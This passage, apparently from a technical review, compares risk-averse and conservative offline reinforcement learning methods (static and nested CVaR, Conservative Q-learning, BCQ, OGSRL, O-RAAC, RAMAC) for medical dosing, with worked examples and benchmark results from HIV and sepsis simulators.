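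Half the patients are in state 1 and half in state 2, and α is 0.5. State 2 always gives a reward of 10. In state 1, a safe action gives 0, and a risky action gives −50 with probability 0.4 and +100 with probability 0.6. The worst half of patients average 0 under the safe action and −14 under the risky one, because that half then consists of the patients at −50 and some of those at 10. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

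The error arises because the equation minimizes over splits of the tail while the action in state 1 can change with the split. A real policy has to fix its action first. With the whole tail in state 1, the equation uses the risky action, whose mean is 40. With 40% of the tail there, it uses the safe action and the value is 6. The minimum is 4, with 60% of the tail in state 1. The two actions also tie at that split, so the equation doesn't rule out the one whose true CVaR is −14.

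Swapping the order this way can only raise the computed value, so any error makes a policy look safer than it is. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't fix this. Hau and colleagues list several later papers that relied on the decomposition, including work on motion planning for automated vehicles. They suggest that the mistake went unnoticed because the method works for evaluating a policy. The threshold method of Bäuerle and Ott doesn't use the swap, so it is unaffected.

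Godbout and Durand (2025) also show, in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, that a single calculation using the decomposition cannot always yield the best policy for every starting level of α, as had been hoped. In their example, the best policies for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state at the same intermediate level of 0.5, but each requires a different action there. A policy that depends only on the state and the current risk level therefore cannot be optimal for all three starting levels.

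### The 2026 Bellman operator

Muni and colleagues return to the threshold method and change when the reward arrives. Instead of charging the whole shortfall at the end, they charge each dose for the change in shortfall that it causes:

$$\tilde r=\min(0,\,z+r)-\min(0,\,z)$$

The paper's example is a short course with γ = 0.5, a starting balance of 0 and rewards of +1, −3, +1 and then nothing. The first reward puts the patient ahead, so the new reward is 0. The loss of 3 leaves the patient 1 point behind, so the new reward is −1. The next gain recovers a point, so the new reward is +1. The original method gives 0 at all three steps. The discounted new rewards add up to −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, which is how far the total return (1 − 1.5 + 0.25) falls short of the threshold. The intermediate terms cancel, so the reward comes earlier but its total stays the same.

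With this reward, the Bellman equation on the enlarged state is

$$\bar v(s,z)=\max_a\left\{\tilde r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\bar v\!\left(s',\tfrac{z+r}{\gamma}\right)\right]\right\}$$

Muni and colleagues prove that repeated updating converges to the correct answer from any bounded starting guess, with the largest error multiplied by at most γ each round. One run covers every starting threshold, and hence every α. The obstacle Godbout and Durand identified doesn't apply, because the method tracks a balance based on what has happened to the patient rather than an intermediate risk level that depends on a hypothetical split of the tail.

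To compute the solution, they round the balance to a grid with spacing Δ and show that the resulting CVaR is off by at most $\gamma\Delta/((1-\gamma)\alpha)$. At γ = 0.95 and α = 0.1 this is 190Δ. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, returns lie between −20 and 20, and guaranteeing an error below 1 point requires about 7,600 grid values for every state. This worst-case bound may be far too pessimistic, but its 1/α factor means that rarer tails need finer grids.

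The tests used a simulated robot crossing a grid with craters, with a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for each crater. As α fell, the robot took longer routes and entered fewer craters, and at low α its CVaR was better than that of a policy trained on the mean. The algorithms store a separate value for every state, which is impossible in dosing when a state consists of up to 400 chart events, and the paper leaves neural networks to future work. Its proof for learning from samples also requires trying every action in every state infinitely often, which a fixed set of records doesn't allow.

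### What nested CVaR costs

Nested CVaR avoids the extra state variable altogether. It puts CVaR where the Bellman equation has an average:

$$V(s)=\max_a\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\,r+\gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

The best dose then depends only on the current state, and preferences never reverse, because the day-one calculation already includes the day-two calculation. But the objective becomes extremely pessimistic over long courses.

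Suppose a patient spends 24 hours in intensive care. Each hour has an independent 10% chance of a one-point drop in the return, with no discounting. Patients average 2.4 drops over the whole course. In the worst tenth of courses, most patients have five or more drops and the average is about 5.2, so static CVaR at α = 0.1 is about −5.2.

Nested CVaR is calculated backward from the last hour. The worst 10% of outcomes in that hour are exactly those with a drop, so the value is −1. One hour earlier, the patient faces either −1 (no drop now) or −2 (a drop now), so the value is −2. Repeating this step back to admission gives −24. Nested CVaR therefore values the day as if a drop were certain in every hour, although the probability of a drop in all 24 hours is 10⁻²⁴.

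The difference comes from how much each measure can distort probabilities. At α = 0.1, static CVaR can weight a whole course at up to ten times its true probability. Nested CVaR can apply that factor of ten at every step, which compounds to 10²⁴ over 24 steps. Under nested CVaR, a treatment certain to lose the patient 20 points would be worth giving to prevent drops that average 2.4 points.

The result also depends on how often staff make a decision. The same patient with the same hourly risk gives these values:

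| Time between decisions | Decisions in 24 hours | Drops assumed by nested CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24 | 24 |
| 2 hours | 12 | 13.2 |
| 6 hours | 4 | 8.7 |
| 24 hours | 1 | 5.2 |

The last row is static CVaR. In the insulin records, glucose checks come at irregular intervals, so nested CVaR could rate a closely watched patient at higher risk than an identical patient checked less often. Raising α makes nested CVaR less pessimistic. With hourly decisions, a level of about 0.46 per step gives 5.2 drops here, but the matching level would differ for another dose or a longer stay. Few clinicians could also say what "the worst 46% of each hour" means.

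Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, chose nested risk for their offline algorithm 1R2R because caution at every step discourages a policy from entering states the records don't cover. Static CVaR may allow a policy to enter such states if doing so has little effect on the overall result. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how to measure performance under nested risk, and they evaluate their policies using static CVaR.

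### CVaR of the remaining return

Many offline algorithms take a simpler approach. They train a *distributional critic*, a network that estimates the whole distribution of the remaining return for each state and dose, usually as a set of quantiles. At each recorded state, they then favour the dose whose remaining return has the best CVaR. O-RAAC and CODAC, which later comparisons use as baselines, both work this way. Moghimi and Ku call the approach "iterative", which could lead readers to confuse it with nested CVaR.

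It optimises a third objective. Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that the resulting policy need not be optimal for static or nested risk, as Moghimi and Ku note, and as Muni and colleagues also note. In the two-day example, it gives every patient the standard dose because, as in the earlier day-two calculation, the remaining return then has a CVaR of 0 instead of −30. The whole policy has a static CVaR of −20, although −18.5 was achievable.

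The 24-hour example shows how it differs from nested CVaR. At admission, the CVaR of the remaining return is −5.2, rather than the −24 given by nested CVaR, because the critic estimates the real distribution of the day's total. With 12 hours left it is about −3.3, and with one hour left it is −1. The assumed loss per remaining hour therefore rises from 0.22 points at admission to 0.28 at the halfway mark and 1 at the end. The hourly risk is constant, but the policy would give up more to avoid an hour of it as discharge approaches, which is hard to justify clinically. This happens because bad luck partly averages out over many hours but not over one.

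### The HIV treatment simulator

The closest thing to a medical test of whether these differences matter in practice uses a simulator of HIV treatment that Ernst and colleagues introduced in 2006. The patient's state consists of six concentrations of cells and virus in the blood. Every 20 days, the policy sets the doses of two drugs, which it can give alone or together. A course has 50 decisions, or 1,000 days. The reward reflects the patient's health and penalises side effects from large doses. The drugs' effectiveness varies randomly at every step, so the same policy can turn out well or badly.

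Moghimi and Ku used the simulator to test an offline method for static risk. Their algorithm repeatedly estimates the distribution of returns from the start of treatment, uses it to set the threshold, and improves the policy for that threshold. It adds the running return and the accumulated discount to the state. The method covers any *spectral* risk measure, including the mean–CVaR objective. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of the quantiles that gives worse outcomes at least as much weight as better ones.

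For finite problems with online learning, Moghimi and Ku prove that the alternation never lowers the score, but it can stop before reaching the best policy. In the two-day example, giving everyone the standard dose puts the 10% quantile at −20. When the threshold is set to −20, no one on the standard dose falls below it, so the policy never changes and its CVaR stays at −20.

For the offline test, every algorithm learned from the same records, which Rigter and colleagues had produced by recording a learning program's trial and error on the simulator until it reached 40% of an expert policy's performance. Moghimi and Ku set α = 0.1 and gave CVaR a weight of λ = 0.6, which makes an outcome in the worst tenth count 16 times as much as one outside it. They trained each algorithm five times and simulated 1,000 courses with each resulting policy. On their scale, 0 is the average return of a random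 policy and 100 that of an expert.

| Algorithm | Objective | Mean | Static CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3BC-MC | Static mean–CVaR | 76.0 | 43.7 |
| TD3BC | Mean | 71.8 | 37.3 |
| IQL | Mean | 58.4 | 19.6 |
| OAC-MC | Static mean–CVaR | 52.8 | 10.3 |
| AWAC | Mean | 46.7 | 3.5 |
| CODAC | Mean–CVaR of the remaining return | 49.1 | 10.9 |
| O-RAAC | Mean–CVaR of the remaining return | 35.0 | 1.9 |

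TD3BC-MC and OAC-MC are Moghimi and Ku's versions of TD3BC and AWAC, two existing algorithms that keep the policy close to the recorded doses. The static objective improved the tail by 6.4 points in one case and 6.8 in the other. It also raised the mean both times, which is odd because the original algorithms optimize only the mean. Some of the gain probably comes from other changes, such as the distributional critic, rather than from risk aversion.

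The table is weaker evidence against using the CVaR of the remaining return. CODAC and O-RAAC differ from TD3BC-MC in much more than the objective, and the base algorithm clearly matters a great deal, since plain TD3BC beats OAC-MC on the tail by 27 points without considering risk. Moghimi and Ku's cleanest comparison changes only the risk measure, but it uses online learning in a simulated trading problem. In that comparison, the iterative version was more conservative and had a lower average return.

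CODAC adds a distributional critic and a risk measure to Conservative Q-learning. Moghimi and Ku suggest that its low scores may come from combining two kinds of caution. The penalty on unfamiliar doses and the repeated focus on bad outcomes may together keep the policy from ever reaching the states where patients do well, which would lower both the mean and the tail. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and O-RAAC, which does not use Conservative Q-learning, did even worse.

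In Rigter and colleagues' own tests on the simulator, CODAC had a static CVaR of 26.7, much better than the 10.9 in Moghimi and Ku's tests. Tuning may account for much of CODAC's poor showing there, because Rigter and colleagues tuned each algorithm on the simulator, while Moghimi and Ku used default settings. If CODAC's two layers of caution were the problem, removing one should have helped more, but plain Conservative Q-learning had a static CVaR of just 27.2. Rigter and colleagues attributed the weak results of CODAC and O-RAAC to the difficulty of learning an accurate distribution of returns from fixed and very noisy records. But TD3BC-MC also depends on a distributional critic, and it did well.

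Nested risk did better than its theory would suggest. 1R2R, which trains its policy inside a learned model of how patients respond, scored 53.9 on static CVaR and 73.5 on the mean. Plain TD3BC scored 35.8 and 70.5 in the same tests, close to Moghimi and Ku's figures, so the two sets of scores seem comparable. If they are, a nested method outscored the best static one on static CVaR. Most of 1R2R's advantage probably comes from the learned model, because RAMBO, a risk-neutral algorithm that also learns a model, scored 52.5.

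## Conservative value learning: caution about doses the records rarely contain

Conservative value learning keeps the ordinary objective of maximizing mean return but lowers the estimates for rarely recorded doses, so that a made-up value, such as the 12 for the five-unit insulin rise, is no longer the highest. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced Conservative Q-learning (CQL) in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

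### The penalty

Ordinary training moves each estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards its Bellman target, written here as $y(s,a)$, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. CQL adds a penalty. In each recorded state $s$, it minimises

$$\beta\Big[\sum_a \mu(a|s)\,Q(s,a)-\sum_a \pi_b(a|s)\,Q(s,a)\Big]+\frac12\sum_a \pi_b(a|s)\big(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2$$

Here μ is a distribution over the doses to penalise, and β is the weight of the penalty. The first sum pushes down the values of doses that are likely under μ, and the second pushes up the values of doses the clinicians gave. The squared term is the usual fit to the target, and it weights each dose by how often it appears in the records.

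Suppose the algorithm stores a separate number for every state and dose. Setting the derivative with respect to $Q(s,a)$ to zero gives $\beta(\mu-\pi_b)+\pi_b(Q-y)=0$, and dividing by $\pi_b$ gives

$$Q(s,a)=y(s,a)-\beta\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)}-1\right)$$

A dose loses value if clinicians gave it less often than μ does, and gains value if they gave it more often.

The earlier example with doses H and L involves a single decision, so the target for each dose is its true mean, 6.7 for H and 5.4 for L. Let β = 0.5 and let μ give each dose a weight of 0.5. If clinicians gave H to 5% of patients and L to the rest, the ratio for H is 0.5/0.05 = 10, the penalty is 0.5 × (10 − 1) = 4.5, and the estimate falls to 2.2. The ratio for L is 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53, which raises its estimate to 5.64.

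| Patients given H in the records | Estimate for H | Estimate for L | Dose chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2 | 5.64 | L |
| 20% | 5.95 | 5.59 | H |
| 50% | 6.7 | 5.4 | H |
| 95% | 6.94 | 0.9 | H |

The choice switches from L to H when H makes up about 16% of the recorded doses.

In practice, the main version of CQL makes μ proportional to $e^{Q}$ rather than uniform, so the penalty falls mostly on the doses with the highest current estimates. In the insulin example, where the network's estimates for the three options were 12, 5 and 4, more than 99% of the weight would fall on the five-unit rise. The data contain no record of that dose to raise its estimate again, so training keeps lowering it until it is no longer much higher than the others.

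### What the bound covers

Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL's estimate of a policy's average value in each recorded state is, with high probability, no higher than the true value. The proof requires μ to equal the policy under evaluation, and β to be large enough to outweigh the error from having finitely many records. It also assumes that every available dose appears at least sometimes in every recorded state, which is rarely true of hospital charts.

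The reason is a short piece of algebra. With μ = π, the penalty on the policy's value at one decision is

$$\beta\sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)}-1\right)=\beta\sum_a\frac{\big(\pi(a|s)-\pi_b(a|s)\big)^2}{\pi_b(a|s)}$$

This is never negative, and it is zero only if the policy copies the clinicians exactly.

The theorem does not bound the value of each dose. In the first row of the table, the estimate for L is 5.64, above its true mean of 5.4. This is consistent with the theorem because the row uses a uniform μ, which is not the resulting policy. When the policy always gives L and μ matches it, the estimate is 5.37, which is below the true value, as the theorem guarantees.

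A stricter version of CQL omits the term that raises the estimated values of recorded doses. Its estimate for every dose is then a lower bound on that dose's true value, but the estimates are more pessimistic. In tests on three datasets from a simulated hopping robot, the standard version underestimated the true return by 7 to 43 points, and the stricter one by 23 to 157.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the finished policy's true average return is at least that of the behaviour policy minus a margin. The margin grows when records are few or the policy departs far from the clinicians' choices, and it shrinks as the policy's advantage in the recorded data grows. Part of the margin scales with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 400 at γ = 0.95, so over a long course of treatment the guarantee may allow a policy much worse than the clinicians'. The proofs cover tables, linear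 models and some neural networks, but Kumar and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

Both results are about averages, so they can hold even when the worst outcomes are bad. When half the patients received H, its estimate of 6.7 is exactly right and the bound holds, but the CVaR of H is still −23.

### Two alternatives to a penalty

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) alongside their account of extrapolation error. BCQ restricts which doses the policy can choose instead of adjusting their estimated values. One network learns to propose doses like those in the records, another may alter each proposal slightly, and the policy takes the proposal with the highest estimated value. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) adapts BCQ to a fixed menu of actions. On data recorded from Atari games, this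 version did better than the existing algorithms, which had failed to match the policy that produced the data.

The heparin study described earlier used a rule of this kind, excluding any dose less than 30% as likely as the clinicians' most common choice. With H and L, that rule excludes H, however strong the evidence for it, until H makes up about 23% of recorded doses. It then allows H without lowering its estimated value. CQL is more flexible, and with H at 5% of recorded doses, it would still choose H if H's true mean were above about 10.1.

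Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a simple version of BCQ does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state, but only if each dose has a single possible result in each state. One record is then enough to show what that dose does in that state, but real patients can respond differently to the same dose.

Another approach trains several networks on the same records and uses the lowest of their estimates, on the theory that the estimates will differ where data are missing. Kumar and colleagues tried this on the three hopping-robot datasets. Even the lowest of 20 estimates exceeded the true return by thousands of points or more, probably because networks with the same design and training data tend to make the same mistakes.

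Disagreement should in theory fade as records accumulate, which is an advantage over the CQL penalty. The penalty depends on a dose's share of the records and not on their number. If clinicians gave H to 5% of 200 patients, the ten records of it have a 74% chance of containing no catastrophe. If they gave it to 5% of 200,000 patients, the 10,000 records of it contain about 300 catastrophes. The penalty at β = 0.5 is 4.5 in both cases. The theory allows a smaller β as the data grow, but the same β has to work for both common and rare kinds of patient.

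### Rarity and danger

Dose H causes severe hypoglycaemia in 3% of patients in every row of the table, but CQL rejects it in only one. The penalty depends on how unusual a dose is in the records, so CQL protects patients from H only where clinicians were already avoiding it, and applies no deduction to a harmful dose in common use.

CQL can also make the opposite mistake and reject the better dose. Suppose H caused no catastrophes and had a true mean of 9, but clinicians gave it to only 5% of patients because it was new. The penalty of 4.5 would reduce its estimate to 4.5, and the policy would choose L. If patients' survival depended on receiving H, the policy would withhold a life-saving treatment because few patients had received it before.

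This objection is limited because $\pi_b$ is the share of *similar* patients who received the dose. An emergency drug may be very rare across a hospital but routine in cardiac arrest. If the chart identifies the arrest and the network recognises it, CQL does not lower the drug's value. CQL can still undervalue drugs that are rare even among the patients they would help, and drugs whose proper use depends on something nobody charted.

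### Where clinicians erred or disagreed

Defenders of conservative methods can reply that keeping doses close to those clinicians give is itself a safeguard. Clinicians avoid doses they know to be dangerous, so a rare dose is often rare for a good reason, and a policy that resembles usual care is unlikely to do much worse than usual care. How reliably rarity indicates danger depends on what kind of mistakes the records contain.

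The reply is fairly well supported when mistakes are scattered. Fujimoto and colleagues recorded 100,000 steps from an expert controller of a simulated robot. The controller acted at random 30% of the time, and noise was added to its other actions. BCQ clearly outperformed the controller, whereas imitation and unrestricted deep learning did poorly. The data contained good actions as well as bad ones, and the rewards were enough to separate them.

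Staying close to clinicians' choices can, however, preserve a mistake that a whole hospital shares. Suppose clinicians gave H to 95% of patients, and severe hypoglycaemia scored −200 instead of −100. The true mean of H would then be 3.7, making H worse than L even on average. CQL with a uniform μ would raise the estimated value of H to 3.94 and cut that of L to 0.9, so the policy would keep prescribing H. The records contain the evidence against H, but the penalty outweighs it unless β is below about 0.18.

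The penalty does very little when clinicians disagreed. If they split evenly between H and L, it leaves both estimates unchanged, and the policy picks the dose with the higher mean. If clinicians gave H to patients who looked robust at the bedside but never charted that impression, H would appear safer in the records than it is, and the penalty would not correct the inflated estimate. A learned policy can help most where clinicians disagree, because the records cover both options, but any protection there has to come from the objective or the reward.

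### When caution becomes excessive

Penalties accumulate over a course of treatment because each Bellman target includes the already reduced value of the next state. Suppose a policy makes 28 insulin decisions and each time chooses a dose that half the clinicians would also have chosen. With μ = π and β = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 points per decision, which adds up to about 7.6 at γ = 0.95. In the insulin dataset described earlier, the reward for a good glucose reading is about 0.51, so 28 good readings in a row are worth about 7.8 with the same discounting. The penalty cancels almost all of that value, even though every dose was common among clinicians.

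Conservative value learning can hide real improvements when it lowers the estimates for some doses more than others. Lowering every estimate by the same amount would leave the ranking of doses unchanged. A smaller β reduces the uneven deductions but weakens the protection against made-up values, and researchers cannot tune β by trying policies on patients.

Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce the pessimism by changing the Bellman update to learn from several recorded steps at a time instead of one. (Their λ is unrelated to the weight on the tail.) This brings the estimates closer to the value of the behaviour policy. They report that the estimates are less pessimistic, and that the learned policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy and consistently beats single-step methods on D4RL, a standard benchmark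 made up largely of simulated robots. But because the method pulls estimates towards the clinicians' own results, it seems unlikely to help much with a good dose that clinicians rarely gave.

### Doses that look normal and states that do not

A course of treatment can be unusual even when each decision in it is common. Suppose many clinicians raise an insulin drip by one unit when glucose is high, but none does so more than three times in a row. A policy that raises it by one unit at eight successive checks stays within common practice for the first three, but from the fourth the patient is on a rate that nobody in the records received. The network then has to extrapolate about both the patient's state and the dose.

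CQL applies its penalty only in recorded states, and training never needs the value of any other state, but the finished policy may encounter unfamiliar states in use. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) make it their central objection to CQL in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*. In their sepsis simulations, CQL led patients into states that lay visibly outside the recorded ones on a two-dimensional plot.

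Yan and colleagues also overstate CQL's limits when they argue that it can imitate clinicians but never improve on them. On one of the hopping-robot datasets, CQL scored 58.0 against 29.0 for plain imitation, and in their own results, estimated mortality is lower under CQL than under the clinicians.

### OGSRL: a guard on states and doses

Yan and colleagues presented their alternative, Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning (OGSRL), at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. OGSRL learns a model of how patients respond to doses, then trains a policy on patients simulated with that model, subject to two kinds of limit.

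The first limit comes from a classifier called a guardian, which draws a tight boundary around the combinations of state and dose in the records, leaving out a small chosen fraction as outliers. Every simulated step outside the boundary adds one penalty point, and the expected discounted total must stay below a threshold. In the insulin example, the first three increases would add no points, but the later ones would because the combination of drip rate and increase is unusual in the records.

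OGSRL's second limit encodes medical knowledge. For sepsis, the policy incurs a cost when blood oxygen saturation falls below 92% or urine output falls below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour. This limit addresses danger directly because it applies however common a dose is. But it limits the *expected* cost, which is an average over patients, so a policy can satisfy it while a few patients spend many hours with very low oxygen, as long as most spend none. A CVaR limit on the same costs would be stricter.

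### What the guarantee assumes

The argument is that, with enough records, the guardian's boundary lies inside the region that the data support, so a policy that respects the boundary stays in that region for a set number of steps with high probability. The learned model is accurate there, so a policy that meets slightly tightened cost limits in the model also meets the real limits and has a nearly optimal mean return.

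The guarantee assumes that every combination inside the supported region has a minimum density of records, which Yan and colleagues call a strong assumption. It also assumes that the densities are smooth and that the designer tunes the shape of the boundary well enough. The link between the discounted cost and the chance of leaving the region rests partly on an argument that Yan and colleagues describe as heuristic. The guarantee applies to a boundary made from polynomials, but the experiments used a simpler density estimate.

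The preprint's theorem on the boundary bounds the failure probability by $e^{-2N^2 g}$, where $N$ is the number of records and $g$ is the gap between two outlier fractions, but its proof yields $e^{-2Ng^2}$. For $g$ = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the printed formula requires 13 records and the derived one about 15,000. The sepsis data could supply that many, but the calculation treats records as independent, and successive records of one patient are not. A more serious flaw is that the proof shows only that the learned region is no larger than one known to be supported, then concludes that it lies inside that region, although a smaller region can still extend outside a larger one.

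Even without these problems, the accuracy of the model would be hard to guarantee. The error bound contains the term $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(N h^{28})}$, where δ is the allowed failure probability and $h$ is the distance over which the model averages similar patients. The exponent 28 is twice the number of patient features (13) plus the number of drugs (2). Halving $h$, so that the model averages over more similar patients, requires $2^{28}$ (about 268 million) times as many records to keep this term the same.

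### The sepsis results

Yan and colleagues used 18,923 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, an older version of the database behind the insulin records. The policy set the volume of intravenous fluid and the maximum vasopressor dose every four hours. The reward was 1 divided by the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24. This reward favours less ill patients, since lowering a score from 2 to 1 adds 0.5 to the reward and lowering one from 20 to 10 adds only 0.05.

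| Policy | Guardian | Cost limits | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | – | – | 6.32% |
| CQL | No | No | 78.9% | 4.86% |
| CQL with guardian | Yes | No | 90.9% | 5.53% |
| Model-based (MB-CPO) | No | Yes | Almost 0 | None |
| Model-based (GMB-TRPO) | Yes | No | 57.1% | 2.32% |
| OGSRL (GMB-CPO) | Yes | Yes | 54.9% | 1.38% |

The clearest finding is that a policy trained inside a learned model needs the guardian. With cost limits alone, the policy almost never agreed with the clinicians, changed vasopressor doses about 12 times as sharply as they did, and produced simulations too unstable to estimate mortality. Adding the guardian raised agreement to 55% and made dose changes about as smooth as the clinicians' own.

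The cost limits seem to have mattered less. OGSRL reduced the number of states with low urine output by 19.6% relative to the clinicians, but the guardian without cost limits reduced it by 19.0%. OGSRL reduced low-oxygen states by 49.8%, while CQL with a guardian and no oxygen limit reduced them by 59.4%.

The guardian also did not improve every result. Adding it raised estimated mortality from 4.86% to 5.53% for CQL and from 4.81% to 5.17% for a variant of CQL. These increases of 0.67 and 0.36 percentage points are slightly larger than the standard deviations of 0.54 and 0.34 points across five training runs without the guardian. The guardian may have blocked some useful treatment, or the lower figures for plain CQL may have come from unfamiliar states where the simulator was wrong, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

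The headline result, a 78% reduction in mortality from 6.32% to 1.38%, was estimated in a simulator that predicts each patient's next state from the most similar past cases. No patient received OGSRL's doses. OGSRL was also trained in a simulator of this type, fitted to the same hospital's records, so a policy that exploited the simulator's errors in training could score well in the test by exploiting the same errors. Yan and colleagues present OGSRL as decision support for clinicians. They warn that one hospital system's treatment practices may not apply in others, and that four-hour steps miss rapid changes in a patient's condition.

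## Algorithms that combine tail risk with conservatism, and what they prove

A CVaR objective does not correct for doses whose estimated outcomes have no basis in the data, and Conservative Q-learning (CQL) ranks doses by their mean outcome alone. Several algorithms therefore combine tail-risk aversion with caution about unfamiliar doses. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) introduced O-RAAC, which it describes as the first fully offline risk-averse algorithm. *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021) followed with CODAC. Rigter and colleagues took a different approach with 1R2R, the nested-risk method described earlier. *RAMAC* (Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani, 2025) introduced the algorithm of the same name.

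| Algorithm | Caution about unfamiliar doses | Caution about bad outcomes | Tests in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-RAAC | Small adjustments to imitated doses | CVaR of the remaining return | Toy car, simulated robots |
| RAMAC | Imitation term in the objective | CVaR of the remaining return | Toy choice problem, simulated robots |
| 1R2R | Disagreement among learned models | Nested CVaR | Simulated robots, currency trading, HIV simulator |
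| CODAC | Penalty on every quantile | CVaR of the remaining return | Simulated robots |

None of the four papers used patient records, and their only medical test was the HIV simulator. The robot results are evidence about whether the algorithms work as designed, but only weak evidence about dosing.

### Learning a whole distribution of returns

An ordinary critic stores one number for each state and dose, which is not enough to compute CVaR. O-RAAC, RAMAC and CODAC therefore use a distributional critic, which takes a state, a dose and a level τ between 0 and 1, and returns an estimate of the τ-quantile of the remaining return. The Bellman equation carries over, with distributions in place of averages:

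$$Z(s,a)\overset{D}{=}r+\gamma Z(s',a')$$

The $D$ means that the two sides have the same distribution.

In each training step, the algorithm takes a recorded decision and draws a random level τ. It then computes a target, which is the reward plus a discounted quantile of the return from the next state, drawn at another random level. If δ is the target minus the current estimate, the *quantile loss* is

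$$\ell_\tau(\delta)=\begin{cases}\tau\,\delta & \text{if }\delta\ge 0\\(1-\tau)\,|\delta| & \text{if }\delta<0\end{cases}$$

At τ = 0.1, a target below the estimate costs nine times as much per point as a target above it. The average loss is therefore smallest when a tenth of the targets fall below the estimate, which makes the estimate the 0.1-quantile. (The algorithms also square small errors, which makes training smoother.)

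Dose H gives +10 in 97% of patients and −100 in 3%. At τ = 0.02, the average loss is 2.1 for an estimate of −100 and 3.2 for an estimate of +10, so training settles on −100. At τ = 0.05, the losses are 5.3 and 3.1, so training settles on +10. Both estimates are correct because the catastrophes occupy the lowest 3% of outcomes, which includes the 2% quantile but not the 5% quantile.

To compute CVaR at α = 0.1, the algorithm averages the critic's quantiles at random levels between 0 and 0.1. A critic that stored only ten evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest at 0.05, would represent H as a guaranteed +10 and compute its CVaR as 10 instead of −23. A network that accepts any level can avoid this error, but it has to learn a jump of 110 points between neighbouring levels, and neural networks tend to smooth out such jumps.

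A distributional critic does not prevent extrapolation error, because a return distribution estimated without supporting data distorts the estimates for earlier decisions, just as an unsupported value estimate does. Ma and colleagues found that O-RAAC's critic, trained on mixed-quality data from a simulated walking robot, predicted an average return of about 770,000 when the true average was about 118.

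### O-RAAC: adjusting imitated doses

O-RAAC first trains a network to produce doses like those in the records. A second network then adjusts each imitated dose $b$ by a limited amount:

$$a=b+\xi(s,b),\qquad |\xi|\le\Phi$$

If the imitated action raises the dose by 2 units and the limit Φ is 0.5 units, the policy can choose any increase between 1.5 and 2.5 units. Training changes the adjustment ξ to increase the critic's estimate of CVaR. BCQ, described earlier, has the same structure but trains the adjustment to increase the estimated mean return.

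Armengol Urpí and colleagues first tested the CVaR part alone, using a version called RAAC that has no imitation network. They ran this test online, with a simulated car that had to reach a goal quickly. The car lost 10 points per step and earned 370 on arrival. Each step above the speed limit carried a 20% chance of losing another 25 points.

| Learner | CVaR at 0.1 | Mean | Steps above the limit | Total steps |
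|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAC | 48.0 | 48.0 | 0 | 33 |
| WCPG | 15.8 | 79.8 | 13 | 24 |
| D4PG (risk-neutral) | 15.6 | 79.8 | 13 | 24 |

RAAC's mean and CVaR are equal because a car that never exceeds the limit faces no random penalties. RAAC lost 31.8 points of mean return and gained 32.4 points of CVaR. On the mean–CVaR objective, the slow car scores higher only when λ is above about 0.495, so this result doesn't establish that RAAC is the better driver. WCPG also maximises CVaR, but it assumes that returns are normally distributed. It underestimated the spread of returns from fast driving and drove like the risk-neutral learner, which is a good reason to learn the whole distribution.

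The offline tests used recordings of three simulated robots, with rare penalties added to the rewards. For the running robot, each step above a set speed had a 10% chance of a 70-point penalty, to represent the robot breaking. On medium-quality recordings, O-RAAC had a CVaR of 214 and a mean of 331, compared with a CVaR of 9 and a mean of 344 for the recorded behaviour. A risk-neutral version had a CVaR of 66 and a mean of 341. RAAC, which lacks the imitation network, had a CVaR of −55 and did much worse than O-RAAC on all six datasets, so the CVaR objective was of little use offline without a constraint keeping the policy near the recorded behaviour.

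Training for α = 0.1 also didn't always give the best CVaR at 0.1. On both running-robot datasets, a version trained for α = 0.25 did better on that measure (252 against 214, and 695 against 595), perhaps because a larger tail is easier to estimate. On the other two robots, the α = 0.25 version did worse.

Armengol Urpí and colleagues also claim that maximising CVaR protects the *average* return against some shifts in distribution. This relies on the property mentioned earlier, that CVaR is the lowest average possible if no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as likely. They argue that this helps offline because a new policy changes how often each outcome occurs. O-RAAC had a higher mean return than the risk-neutral algorithm BEAR on expert recordings of the walking robot (2,006 against 1,783), but BEAR had the higher mean on medium-quality recordings for two of the three robots.

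The mathematics is sound, but its scope is narrow offline because the algorithm applies the 1/α cap to the critic's *estimated* distribution. If the critic assigns a catastrophe a probability of 1%, maximising CVaR at α = 0.1 guards against that probability rising to 10%. If the critic assigns it a probability of zero, reweighting leaves it at zero, so maximising CVaR gives no protection against it.

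### RAMAC: imitation inside the objective

Fukazawa and colleagues object that O-RAAC's adjustments can produce doses that nobody gave. For example, if clinicians only ever left an insulin drip alone or cut it by four units, an adjustment of one unit could turn a cut of four into a cut of three, which no clinician had made.

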